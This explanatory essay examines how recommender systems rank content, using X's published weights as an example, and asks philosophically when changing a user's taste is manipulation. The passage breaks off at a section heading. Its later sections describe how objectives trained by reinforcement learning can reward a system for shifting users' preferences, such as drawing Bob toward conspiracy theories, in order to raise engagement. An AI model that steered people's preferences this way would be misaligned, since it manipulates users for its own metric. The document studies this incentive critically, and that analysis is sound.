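# Recommender systems and the line between forming taste and manipulating it

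## What a recommender does and what has to be judged

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as songs, videos, posts, news articles or products, for a particular user. Examples include the YouTube homepage, the Facebook News Feed and the personalized playlists on a music service. The first social media feeds simply showed posts from followed accounts, newest first, which is now called a chronological feed. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* explains why the industry moved on. As a platform grows, its content multiplies but a user's free time does not, so recency becomes a steadily worse guide to which post is most interesting, and anyone who wants an audience has a reason to flood the feed.

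People have always picked up tastes from radio stations, older siblings and bookshop tables. A recommender, by contrast, chooses for each person individually, based on their past behaviour, and aims to raise a metric that the company treats as its measure of success. That metric is usually engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. When someone's taste changes under such a system, the system may have helped them discover something, or they may have become easier to satisfy.

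### How a feed comes together

Most platforms keep their ranking code private, but the general design is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A quick, rough model then narrows the rest to plausible candidates, typically around 500. Google says this step reduces billions of YouTube videos to hundreds or thousands.

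Ranking the candidates takes more computation than selecting them. For each candidate, models trained on past engagement predict how likely the user is to click, like, comment, share or linger. A formula combines these predictions into one score, and the software sorts the candidates by score. It then checks the list as a whole, so that eight posts on the same scandal do not crowd out everything else. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), this check has a commercial motive, because a less varied feed may engage people more in the short term but spoil the platform for them over time. The top items appear on the screen, and any responses from the user become training data for the next version of the models.

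X, formerly Twitter, offers the best public view of these steps. In August 2026 it released much of the code behind its "For You" feed, including the parameters that weigh one signal against another. It held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to JOPR's walkthrough of the release, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system handles a few thousand candidates per request, makes about sixty predictions for each, and puts 35 posts in the finished feed. These figures deserve a little caution because the walkthrough is a secondary source and its writer read the code with AI help.

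### A ranking with two posts

In its documentation, X (2026) gives the core formula as a sum:

Final score = Σ (weight × P(action))

P(action) is the predicted chance that this user will take a given action on this post. Each action has its own weight, and the weights for blocking, muting and reporting are negative.

Suppose a recommender has two candidate posts for a user, both from accounts she follows. One is a photograph of a renovated kitchen, and the other is a sour remark about cyclists. The models predict that she is more likely to like the photograph and more likely to reply to the remark. A like has a weight of 0.5.

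| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 1 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen photograph | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Remark about cyclists | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

With a reply weight of 1, the photograph scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.16 and comes first. With a reply weight of 5, the remark scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.25 and overtakes it. Someone at the company can reverse the order by raising the reply weight above about 3.3, without any change in the user or the predictions.

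JOPR found the weights of 0.5 and 5 in X's August code. That code also raises the reply weight to 20 for certain original posts when the author and reader follow each other. If the owner of the kitchen follows our user back, the photograph can score 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 and return to the top.

Companies adjust these numbers often. When Twitter first published its weights in 2023, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relayed an interpretation in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* then listed revised values that made a reply worth 27 likes. In the August 2026 code, a reply is worth 10 likes.

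The weights multiply predicted chances, so one actual reply does not equal or cancel ten actual likes. A high weight also does not simply reflect how much the company values an action. JOPR points to an explanation in the code: replies are far rarer than likes, and a rare action needs a larger weight before its small predicted chance can affect the order. Thorburn and colleagues add that real formulas contain terms besides engagement, such as a penalty for news that is probably low quality. The engagement terms still largely determine the order, and they are based on what people did, which is not what the judgement about taste concerns.

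### What one log entry can mean

Suppose a platform's log shows that late one night a user played a 14-minute video about a fasting diet to the end. For the ranking models, this is a strong positive signal, but it is much less clear how the video affected the user.

The viewer's behaviour was to let a video run to its last second, and the log entry would look the same if she had fallen asleep.

A user's attention is what she looked at and listened to, and a video can hold it without pleasing her. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not count time spent looking, and he welcomed this because optimizing for that time amplifies material that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. X's August 2026 code does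 count it, at 0.004 per predicted second.

A false belief could also explain the entry. She may have thought that the presenter was a doctor, or that the last minute would contain the meal plan. If she had known otherwise, she would have left early without any change in her likes and dislikes.

Or she may enjoy diet videos, which would be a preference. A preference is what a person likes or would choose, as distinct from what the log records. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines it broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking. The paper distinguishes preferences, which concern how the world ought to be, from beliefs about how it is.

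People also have preferences about their own preferences. Someone might enjoy diet videos and wish she didn't, or find them dull but watch them hoping to become interested in nutrition. Philosophers call these second-order preferences, and some papers, including one by Franklin and colleagues, use the term "meta-preferences".

More log entries would narrow the possibilities, since a sleeping user presumably does not search for a sequel, but they would not settle the matter. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, and the inference requires an assumption about how well people choose. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot establish both what an agent prefers and how rational it is without adding normative assumptions. Someone who watches a diet video to the end may like diet videos and be choosing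 well, or may not like them and be choosing poorly.

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. Their answers, called stated preferences, have weaknesses of their own, because people answer dishonestly and the wording of a question sways them. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has largely dropped ratings for a different reason, which is that they predict behaviour less well. That makes sense if the goal is to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that ratings were a worse guide to what people like.

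### The feedback loop and the horizon

A recommender learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations helped to produce. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines this feedback loop as a cycle in which people's choices supply the training data and the resulting recommendations influence their next choices. On X, this can happen quickly. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the model bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, so one evening of engaging with arguments about cyclists can make up a large share of the record.

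*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes a feedback loop that runs through the person from one that runs through the data. In the first, the articles a reader receives influence the reader's opinions. In the second, the system's decisions determine which data are later available for training. The second loop can fill a feed with short clips even if the viewer's taste hasn't changed. The system offers mostly clips, so the log records mostly clips, and the retrained model has little else to learn from. But a feed can also change the viewer's taste. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes before a preference and helps to create it.

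Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the cycle with purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music service Last.fm. Each simulated user took an item from the recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently, and the recommender retrained at regular intervals. At the end of the run, users who relied more on recommendations could appear to consume a wider variety of items than those who relied on them less. But at any given level of reliance, individual variety fell over time under every recommender in the study. This is relevant to the filter-bubble claim that personalization isolates people in content matching what they already believe or like. It does not show that anyone's taste narrowed, because the simulation computes users' independent choices from popularity and past consumption and has no separate measure of liking.

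How far ahead a system optimizes also matters. A myopic system maximizes the response to the next item only, while a long-horizon system maximizes total engagement over many interactions. Suppose a music service has ten slots to fill. Familiar pop has a 0.6 chance of a full play in each slot, for six expected plays. An unfamiliar style has a 0.3 chance in the first two slots and, once the listener has warmed to it, a 0.8 chance in the other eight, for seven expected plays. The myopic system plays pop every time because pop always has the better chance in the next slot. The long-horizon system plays the unfamiliar style because changing the listener's taste produces more plays in total. Given the same probabilities, it would do this whether the unfamiliar material was jazz or angry gossip.

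Designers have an ordinary reason to look beyond immediate clicks. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that clicks are an imperfect proxy for longer-term goals, such as how often people come back. The usual tool for pursuing these goals is reinforcement learning, which trains software to maximize reward accumulated over a sequence of actions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) warns that this gives the system an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's co-authors, has made a similar claim, that feeds make their users more predictable. The paper adds that myopic systems can also move users in undesirable directions, even without that incentive.

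It can be hard to tell which kind of system a company is running. A recommender may pick items greedily, one at a time, but pick each for its predicted effect on a long-term metric. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that, under mild assumptions, repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system will push it towards the same behaviour as reinforcement learning. On that view, its real horizon is the longest one among the metrics it optimizes. The paper concedes that its model is simplified and that filtering and re-ranking may reduce the influence, though nobody has yet studied by how much in practice.

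### Three users

The rest of the judgement needs people in it, and three invented ones will do.

A pop listener uses a streaming service that occasionally adds a jazz record to her queue. She skips the first few. By spring she lets them play, and by autumn she is buying concert tickets and can say what she listens for in a bass line.

A man who watches long documentaries opens a video app most evenings. Its homepage shows him more short clips each month, and he taps on them. After a year he watches nothing longer than two minutes.

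A language learner wants to learn to enjoy harder French films, with fast dialogue and no subtitles. After work she picks sitcoms she can follow half asleep, and her feed recommends more of them.

A company that measures only engagement could count all three as successes. The question is whether the system helped each of them develop their own taste or made them easier to satisfy, and how anyone could tell.

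Pointing out that people got what they clicked on is not enough to defend a recommender, because the system chose what to show them, ordered it by weights somebody had set, and had already influenced them with earlier recommendations. The documentary viewer's taps may show only that something caught the viewer's attention. For the language learner, this defence nearly restates the complaint, since she gets the sitcoms she clicks on but wants to like something else.

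The opposite answer, that the system wronged its users by changing them, is too broad. Carroll and colleagues accept that any recommender policy will have some influence on what its users prefer. If influence alone were wrong, it would be wrong to lead the pop listener to jazz, and the language learner's feed would be the best of the three because it didn't change her, a ranking hardly anyone would accept.

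The listener and the documentary viewer might even leave similar logs, in which a new kind of item appears and its plays rise while plays of the old kind dwindle. If her change was a discovery and his was not, the difference has to come from how each change happened, what each of them thinks of it, and what they would have come to like with a different feed.

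## Setting the standard: when is a change of taste legitimate?

Philosophers who have tried to distinguish unobjectionable changes of taste from those that seem imposed on a person mostly ask either whether the person endorses the change or how it came about. They usually discuss addicts, brainwashing victims and people choosing careers, but their arguments apply to recommender feeds with little adjustment.

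### Wanting to want something

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of endorsement in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A craving for a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of the craving is a second-order one. Frankfurt considers the second-order volition most important, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His example of a second-order desire without such a volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug.

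Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his craving and wants not to act on it, but takes the drug anyway. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. Neither has free will on Frankfurt's account, because a person exercises freedom of the will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions", as quoted in course notes from Pomona College. The unwilling addict fails to do this, and the wanton has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt adds that people can also feel unfree when they notice that their will matches their second-order volitions only by chance. If a company changed its recommender's weights next month and the language learner started watching French films, she would be acting on the desire she wanted to act on, but mostly by luck.

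Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) treats autonomy more as an ability than as a match between desires. As Arielli explains in *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste* (2016), Dworkin counts a person as autonomous if she can reflect on her preferences and change them when she thinks it necessary. Changing them may take work, and Arielli lists common methods, including repeated exposure to the thing one hopes to like, spending time with people who already like it, comparing it with things one enjoys, and behaving as if one already had the taste. A recommender could help or hinder several of these.

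Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply second-order preferences to recommenders. Users welcome some of the changes in taste that recommenders cause, but a welcome change and an unwelcome one can have the same cause, so causal analysis alone cannot tell them apart. They argue that telling them apart requires learning what users think of their own preferences. They also distinguish a wish about a present preference from a wish about a future one. Someone with a guilty pleasure may have no plans to give it up, whereas one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and hopes to like them some day, so as not to miss out on dishes made with them.

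For two of the three users this works well. The pop listener likes jazz and, judging by the concert tickets, is glad that she does. The language learner wants to enjoy difficult French films, but her feed keeps showing her sitcoms. Her tastes haven't changed, but Ashton and Franklin count that as a bad outcome too, because a recommender that keeps people from developing the preferences they want can trap them in ones they don't want.

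The documentary viewer is a harder case, because we can't tell from his taps what he thinks of watching clips. He may wish he still had the patience for a two-hour film, which would make him something like the unwilling addict. He may be relieved that he no longer sits through them. Or he may never have thought about it, in which case he has no second-order preference for anyone to respect or violate.

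The second-order preference should not always take priority either. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak one should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Arielli points out that many second-order preferences are only loose judgements about what a better self would enjoy. A person can sincerely believe that Nobel laureates write the best books without ever having wanted to read one. If the language learner's interest in French cinema is like that, the sitcoms are doing her little harm.

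### Why clicks are weak evidence of endorsement

Even if the language learner's wish is serious, the recommender still has to detect it, and Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that engagement data won't reveal it. As with the diet video, someone might watch for a few seconds for several reasons, only some of which involve a view about whether such videos are worth watching. Brown follows the economist Amartya Sen, who held in the 1970s that finding out what people prefer takes introspection and discussion as well as observing their behavior.

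Brown concludes that recommenders built on behavioural signals create a mismatch between first-order and second-order desires "by design". This is a stronger claim than the ambiguity of the signals supports. If clicks were merely uninformative about second-order desires, a feed built on them would sometimes serve those desires and sometimes not. The mismatch is systematic only if the most engaging content is, at least fairly often, content that people would reject on reflection.

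Brown does cite some evidence of this. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that people use these services more than they would choose to in advance, but weaker evidence about taste, since a person can want to spend less time on her phone and still be content with what she watches there.

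### When the feed produces the endorsement

Suppose somebody asks the documentary viewer what he thinks of his new taste. He says that he likes clips, is happy to like them, and now finds documentaries self-important. If endorsement is the standard, he has no grounds for complaint, even though the year of clips that changed his taste may also have changed his opinion of it.

Philosophers have invented cases to isolate this problem. Susan Wolf's JoJo is a dictator's son who grows up admiring his father, becomes just as cruel and wholeheartedly approves of his own cruelty. Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works all hours because, over many years, she came to value it. Beth takes life more easily until her dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values overnight. In the morning, Beth endorses her new desires as fully as Ann endorses hers. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola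 (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, mention both cases and note that defenders of theories based on the person's own endorsement usually have to accept counterintuitive conclusions about manipulation. In this case, they would have to accept that Beth is as autonomous as Ann.

Ashton and Franklin concede that, under their own proposal, a recommender required to respect second-order preferences could change those first and then have permission to change the rest. They leave open how easily it could do so, but take some comfort in second-order preferences being more stable. A fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch, but changing your wish to be healthy would take something more like a chronic illness. However, a feed can influence someone every evening for years, so the comparison with a restaurant may be too reassuring.

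Bonicalzi and colleagues describe one way recommenders might change a user's taste. The systems sort people into categories and show them more of what others in the same category like. A user who keeps seeing these recommendations may start to think of herself as a fan of a genre, or a member of a group, that meant little to her before.

A user may also be wrong about why she keeps seeing certain content. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim living abroad, whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah infers that she has been behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her relatives to resist that tendency. But the system may have responded only to her neighbourhood. If so, she would fully endorse a decision that she made because of a mistake about how the feed works.

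### The earlier self or the later one

If the later self's approval is suspect, the earlier self could decide instead, but that rule could block good changes of taste as well as bad ones. The man who loved long documentaries would probably have refused a year of clips, so the rule would have protected him. But the pop listener skipped the first few jazz records and might well have refused a year of them, in which case the rule would have kept her from discovering jazz.

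People also underestimate how much their tastes will change. Arielli describes a study by Jordi Quoidbach and Daniel Gilbert that asked about 20,000 people about their tastes. Most accepted that their tastes had changed in the past but expected their current ones to last. A user who sets her preferences permanently is likely to make the same mistake.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a deeper reason for doubting the earlier self. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, and some also change what she cares about. Having a child may do both, as would becoming a vampire, Paul's best-known thought experiment. Someone deciding beforehand can't calculate how good the outcome will be for her, because she doesn't know what it is like and will judge it by values she doesn't yet have. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking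 instead whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become.

According to Brown, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks people can know more than this, and that it is rational to look at how things turned out for others like oneself. A recommender does something close to this when it predicts a user's response from the behaviour of similar users. But its data usually show how many similar listeners kept playing jazz, when the comparison requires knowing how many were glad they had started.

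Most changes of taste are much smaller than parenthood. A listener can try a jazz record for three minutes and skip it, so she loses almost nothing by finding out whether she likes it. Paul's problem is more serious when a change is gradual and hard to undo. If a year of watching short clips makes someone less able to follow a long film, he never had a point at which he could decide whether he wanted that change.

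Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks that people can do more than take a chance on their future selves. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about it, so she can't fully understand her reason for taking the class, but she knows this and is working to understand it better. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value she will grasp properly only later. A student who only wanted an easy grade would have no such reason. The aspiring student's later self has some authority because she already treats that self's judgement as better than her own.

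The language learner fits this description almost exactly. The pop listener fits it partly. She never set out to like jazz, but at some point she stopped skipping the records, and by autumn she could say what she listened for. The documentary viewer showed no sign of trying to appreciate clips more fully, but that doesn't establish that his feed manipulated him. Aspiration is good evidence that a change was the person's own, but its absence shows rather little, because people often come to like a song they hear in a café without trying to, and nobody thinks the café wronged them.

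A different worry is that the later self is content only because it has stopped seeing alternatives. The standard treatment is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. The fox's desires shrink to fit what he can get, through a process he neither chooses nor notices. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately sets out to want what is within reach. Arielli gives the example of an admirer of "degenerate art" in Nazi Germany who hides her enthusiasm for so long that she loses it.

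Elster also offers a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing options return, while a person who has learned from trying both options keeps her new preference. The platform could test the documentary viewer's preference by putting long films back on his homepage for a few months. If he returns to them, his contentment with clips was probably sour grapes. If he doesn't, he may have learned that he prefers clips, although a strong habit could produce the same result.

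Unlike the fox, who can't reach the grapes, the viewer could have searched for documentaries on any evening that year. Feeds seldom remove an option altogether, but they make it less visible and add some effort. The case for calling his preference adaptive therefore depends on how much that effort mattered when he was tired in the evening, and on what he would have come to like with a different homepage. Judging the latter requires a baseline to compare him with.

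### How the change came about

Asking whether the viewer endorses his own endorsement does not settle the doubt about endorsement, because the same doubt applies at that level and at every level above it. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses to this regress. Philosophers such as Frankfurt try to end it within the structure of a person's desires, while others, such as Dworkin, turn to the procedure by which the person came to hold those desires.

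Dworkin's condition is "procedural independence". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, it requires that a person's critical reflection be free from manipulation, coercion, unacceptable social conditioning and internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance. It places no limits on what she can value. This gives the right answer about Beth, whose brainwashers plainly interfered with her reflection. But the entry adds that a theory of this kind must spell out its conditions. A standard that counts endorsement unless manipulation produced it therefore has to define manipulation.

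*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation, in Brown's summary, as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. Their example is a leaked Facebook strategy document that described how the company could use posts, pictures and other activity to work out when young people felt stressed, defeated or worthless. The company could then aim advertisements at them while they were insecure and more likely to click.

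The definition fits the documentary viewer if his app has learned that he taps on almost anything when he is tired. It doesn't fit the pop listener, who could see the jazz records in her queue and skip them. The language learner falls in between, because her feed may well take advantage of her tiredness after work, but she knows that it is recommending sitcoms.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt. A relative who sulks until the family agrees to his choice of restaurant does so openly, and a countdown to the next episode is also in plain view. Ashton and Franklin think that people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works. This matters for X, where anyone can now look up how much weight a reply carries in ranking posts. Publishing that weight makes the influence less hidden, but it doesn't change which post appears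 first.

Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a certain effect, and doesn't choose the method in order to show the other person what reasons she has. In a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "careless" with "indifferent" because readers kept picturing someone lazy, when manipulators often plan with great care. The post gives the example of fake news, which people often share to show which group they belong to. This motive explains their choice better than any wish to reveal reasons to their readers.

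A ranking model has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so it matters which of these definitions can apply to it. The exploitation half of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition applies fairly easily, because a model can come to exploit a weakness that nobody at the company looked for. But their definition also refers to the manipulator's ends, which have to belong to someone. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe a traditional view that computers inherit their makers' aims, and a more recent view that intelligent systems are themselves goal-directed agents. On the traditional view, the company is accused of manipulation, and proving the charge may require evidence of what people there knew and wanted.

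Klenk's account requires less. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on the same Cardiff University blog, widens the subject from intended influence to influence that is not accidental, including that of recommender systems and generative AI. A recommender's output is certainly not accidental. If the system showed a clip because it had the highest predicted engagement, and the viewer's reasons for watching or not watching did not affect the choice, the influence was indifferent. One can establish this from the system's design without knowing anyone's state of mind.

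This makes indifference the easier test to apply to software, but it is rather blunt. The music service may have queued jazz for the pop listener only because listeners like her stay subscribed longer. Its influence would then be just as indifferent as the video app's, yet she has acquired a taste she values and can explain. Klenk's test works better for judging how a system selects items than for judging the taste that results. The listener has still made a discovery, even if a company with an indifferent system can't take much credit for it.

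Conversely, an experienced user may see through every piece of clickbait in her feed, so that it has no effect on her and she remains autonomous. Bonicalzi and colleagues still count this as a wrong, because the designers ignored her right to be treated as autonomous when they set out to exploit her.

People have views about how their tastes are changed as well as about the results. Franklin and colleagues call these views preference-change preferences, and report Ben Colburn's (2011) argument that influence a person is unaware of interferes with her autonomy, because she can't correctly understand why she has a preference if she doesn't know what produced it. The pop listener could give a fairly accurate history of her interest in jazz, but the documentary viewer might say that he had lost interest in long films, never having noticed that his homepage offered fewer of them each month.

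Nora Ammann's series of posts *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes in human values and should also avoid preventing legitimate ones. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect how those values develop. She judges whether a change is legitimate mainly by how far the person determined it themselves.

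This explains what is wrong in the language learner's case better than any definition of manipulation. She was trying to change in a way she had chosen, and the feed made that harder, which is wrong even if nobody deceived her or exploited a weakness. A designer who responded to worries about influence by trying to keep everyone's tastes as they are would make chosen changes harder for many more people.

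Self-determination doesn't remove the conflict between earlier and later selves, though. The learner could block every sitcom for a year, but by spring she might be exhausted, sick of films without subtitles and annoyed that she chose the setting. She would be exercising self-determination both in setting the block and in lifting it. A block that she can reverse after a day's wait seems a reasonable compromise, since she could still change her mind but couldn't lift the block on impulse one tired evening.

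### The case for recommenders

This may seem to hold recommenders to a standard that no other influence meets. Bonicalzi and colleagues draw on a large literature in psychology and behavioural economics, some of it contested, to argue that situations and other people affect our choices far more than we like to think. If autonomy required freedom from all outside influence, nobody would have it. Arielli similarly argues that there are no true preferences, untouched by influence, to protect, so the useful distinction is between people who reflect on what formed their tastes and people who don't.

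Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that recommenders can support autonomy as well as threaten it. They distinguish theories that treat autonomy as acting on motives one recognizes as one's own from theories that treat it as responding to good reasons. Recommendations can help with both. By filtering out thousands of irrelevant options, they make it easier for people to act on their interests and to think properly about the few options that remain. They can also introduce people to things they would never have considered, and may even give them a clearer picture of their tastes than introspection does, since introspection is often unreliable.

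Brown discusses Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on an algorithm to learn what is in one's own mind, because that means giving up the task of making up one's mind. Brown replies that the recommendations only prompted House to ask a question, which she thought about and answered herself. The recommender therefore started the kind of reflection that Frankfurt and Dworkin ask for.

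Even so, not all influence is alike. An older sister who presses jazz records on her brother usually wants him to hear what she hears in them. Klenk's distinction captures the difference between her and a system designed to keep him listening. For Bonicalzi and colleagues, concern begins when a recommender exploits users' cognitive weaknesses to override what they want, especially for someone else's benefit, and gets them to act on motives they would have rejected with enough time and attention to consider them.

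The exact position of this line is less clear. Bonicalzi and colleagues acknowledge that theories based on a person's history offer no easy, non-arbitrary way to separate causes that undermine autonomy from those that are part of ordinary life. The sister may be exploiting her brother's admiration for her. Asking several questions about a case is therefore safer than relying on one definition.

### The questions to ask

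Taken together, these accounts yield seven questions about a change of taste:

1. On reflection, does the person want to have this taste? This is Frankfurt's question, which Ashton and Franklin apply to recommenders. Brown adds that the answer has to come from something other than clicks.
2. Was she able to step back from the taste and revise it, without interference in her thinking? Dworkin supplies this one. Bonicalzi and colleagues supply a practical version, which is whether she would have gone along with the influence given enough time and attention.
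3. If she couldn't judge the new taste in advance, did she choose to find out what it was like (Paul), or work at learning to appreciate it (Callard)?
4. Would she keep the taste if the options missing from her feed came back? (Elster)
5. Did the influence depend on her not noticing it, or on a weakness such as tiredness or insecurity? (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum)
6. Did her reasons play any part in how the system chose what to show her? (Klenk)
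7. Was she trying to change in some other way, and did the system make that harder? (Ammann)

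## Checking the objective: does it reward changing the user?

Most of the seven questions depend on the user's own account of her taste. Before asking them, an investigator can examine the recommender's training objective, the quantity the system is trained to increase. If the system would score higher by changing people's tastes than by serving the tastes they already have, the objective contains an incentive to influence users. An investigator who knows the objective and can reasonably guess how tastes respond to a feed can look for this incentive with only pencil and paper.

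### Russell's claim and Freitas-Groff's question

Stuart Russell makes the best-known accusation of this kind in *Human Compatible* (2019). He considers feeds that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items she sees. He says the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show her things she likes, because a company can keep showing a predictable person items she will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the results.

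In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Freitas-Groff (2021) grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users to make them more predictable, but doubts that the systems of the time did. He argues that changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would be negligible compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already want to click. A feed can also make someone more predictable by introducing her to a channel with many follow-up videos, which gives her new information without changing her preferences. He asked whether anyone had evidence, preferably empirical, for Russell's claim.

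He posted the same question to a discussion forum as zdgroff (2021). The replies didn't settle it, but one commenter offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a feed that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and some of them become more extreme. Radicalization would then be a side effect that brings in no extra clicks. Another commenter objected that training selects whichever model performs best, so it hardly matters whether the model radicalizes anyone "intentionally". The first commenter agreed to drop the word and asked a more useful question, which was whether training would still select a model that shows extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable.

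The music service with ten slots to fill shows how to use this question as a test. The unfamiliar style beat pop by seven expected plays to six because the listener warmed to it. If she never did, the chance of a full play would stay at 0.3, the unfamiliar style would get 10 × 0.3 = 3 expected plays, and the long-horizon system would choose pop. So the system had chosen the unfamiliar style because of the change in her taste. The test gives a different result for a myopic feed full of extreme posts. The feed would show those posts whether or not they affected anybody, because they have the best chance of a click tonight.

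### Writing the changing user into the model

Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each step. The reward rule stays fixed, so the process doesn't naturally represent a person whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the model to include the person's "cognitive state", θ, alongside the state of the world, s. The cognitive state covers anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The system's actions can change both s and θ, and each θ has its own reward function.

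One objective for such a system is to score each step by the preferences the person holds at that step:

Total = Σ R[θₜ](sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here aₜ is what the system does at step t, and H is the horizon, the number of steps it takes into account. The paper calls this the real-time reward objective. It argues that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning optimize something close to it, though perhaps nobody chose it. Their reward is engagement, and each click reflects the user's preferences at the time she clicks. If showing her something today makes her click more next month, those later clicks count in full toward the reward.

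In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories in his feed at first, but one exposure makes him want them. That first exposure scores −100 because he evaluates it with his original preferences, and every later one scores +100 because he evaluates it with his new ones. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences. The table below uses a reward of 10 per step for doing nothing, which comes from a second example in the paper with the same mathematical structure.

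| Horizon (steps) | Expose Bob every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Exposure scores higher than inaction once the horizon exceeds two steps, and its advantage then grows by 90 with each further step. The original Bob would score three exposures at −300 and three steps of inaction at 30. His objection barely affects the total because the changed Bob scores every step after the first.

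The 2024 paper also proves a more general result for settings with two cognitive states, where actions have predictable consequences and the user can't be changed back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influencing the user is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the reward lost in making the change is limited while the gain keeps accumulating.

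Adding the original Bob's scores to the converted Bob's only makes sense if a point from one is worth as much as a point from the other, and nothing in the training data establishes that. A defender of real-time scoring might object that the example is rigged, because if conversion is so bad for Bob, the original Bob should have scored it at −1,000. The paper answers that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep outdoing each other forever.

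A smaller example in the paper describes a person with a calm state and an excitable one. When calm, she rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. When excitable, she rates them 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states, but leaving her alone returns her to the calm state, where her ratings are lower. Starting from calm, leaving her alone for three steps totals 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time objective therefore scores influence higher, even though she doesn't want it in either state. A feed that counts clicks could do the same to a user who clicks more when agitated, even if she dislikes being agitated in either mood.

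The paper's definition of an incentive for influence is broader than Russell's claim. Under this definition, an objective creates an incentive whenever every policy that maximizes the objective changes the course of the person's preferences, compared with a system that does nothing. If extreme posts get the most clicks tonight and also make readers more extreme, the objective creates such an incentive, even though the change is a side effect and the system gains nothing from it. Russell's claim is about systems that do gain from the change. Designers need to know which case they have, because a shorter horizon can remove the reward for changing people but won't stop a system from showing extreme posts that get the most clicks tonight.

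### Scoring by the preferences a person starts with

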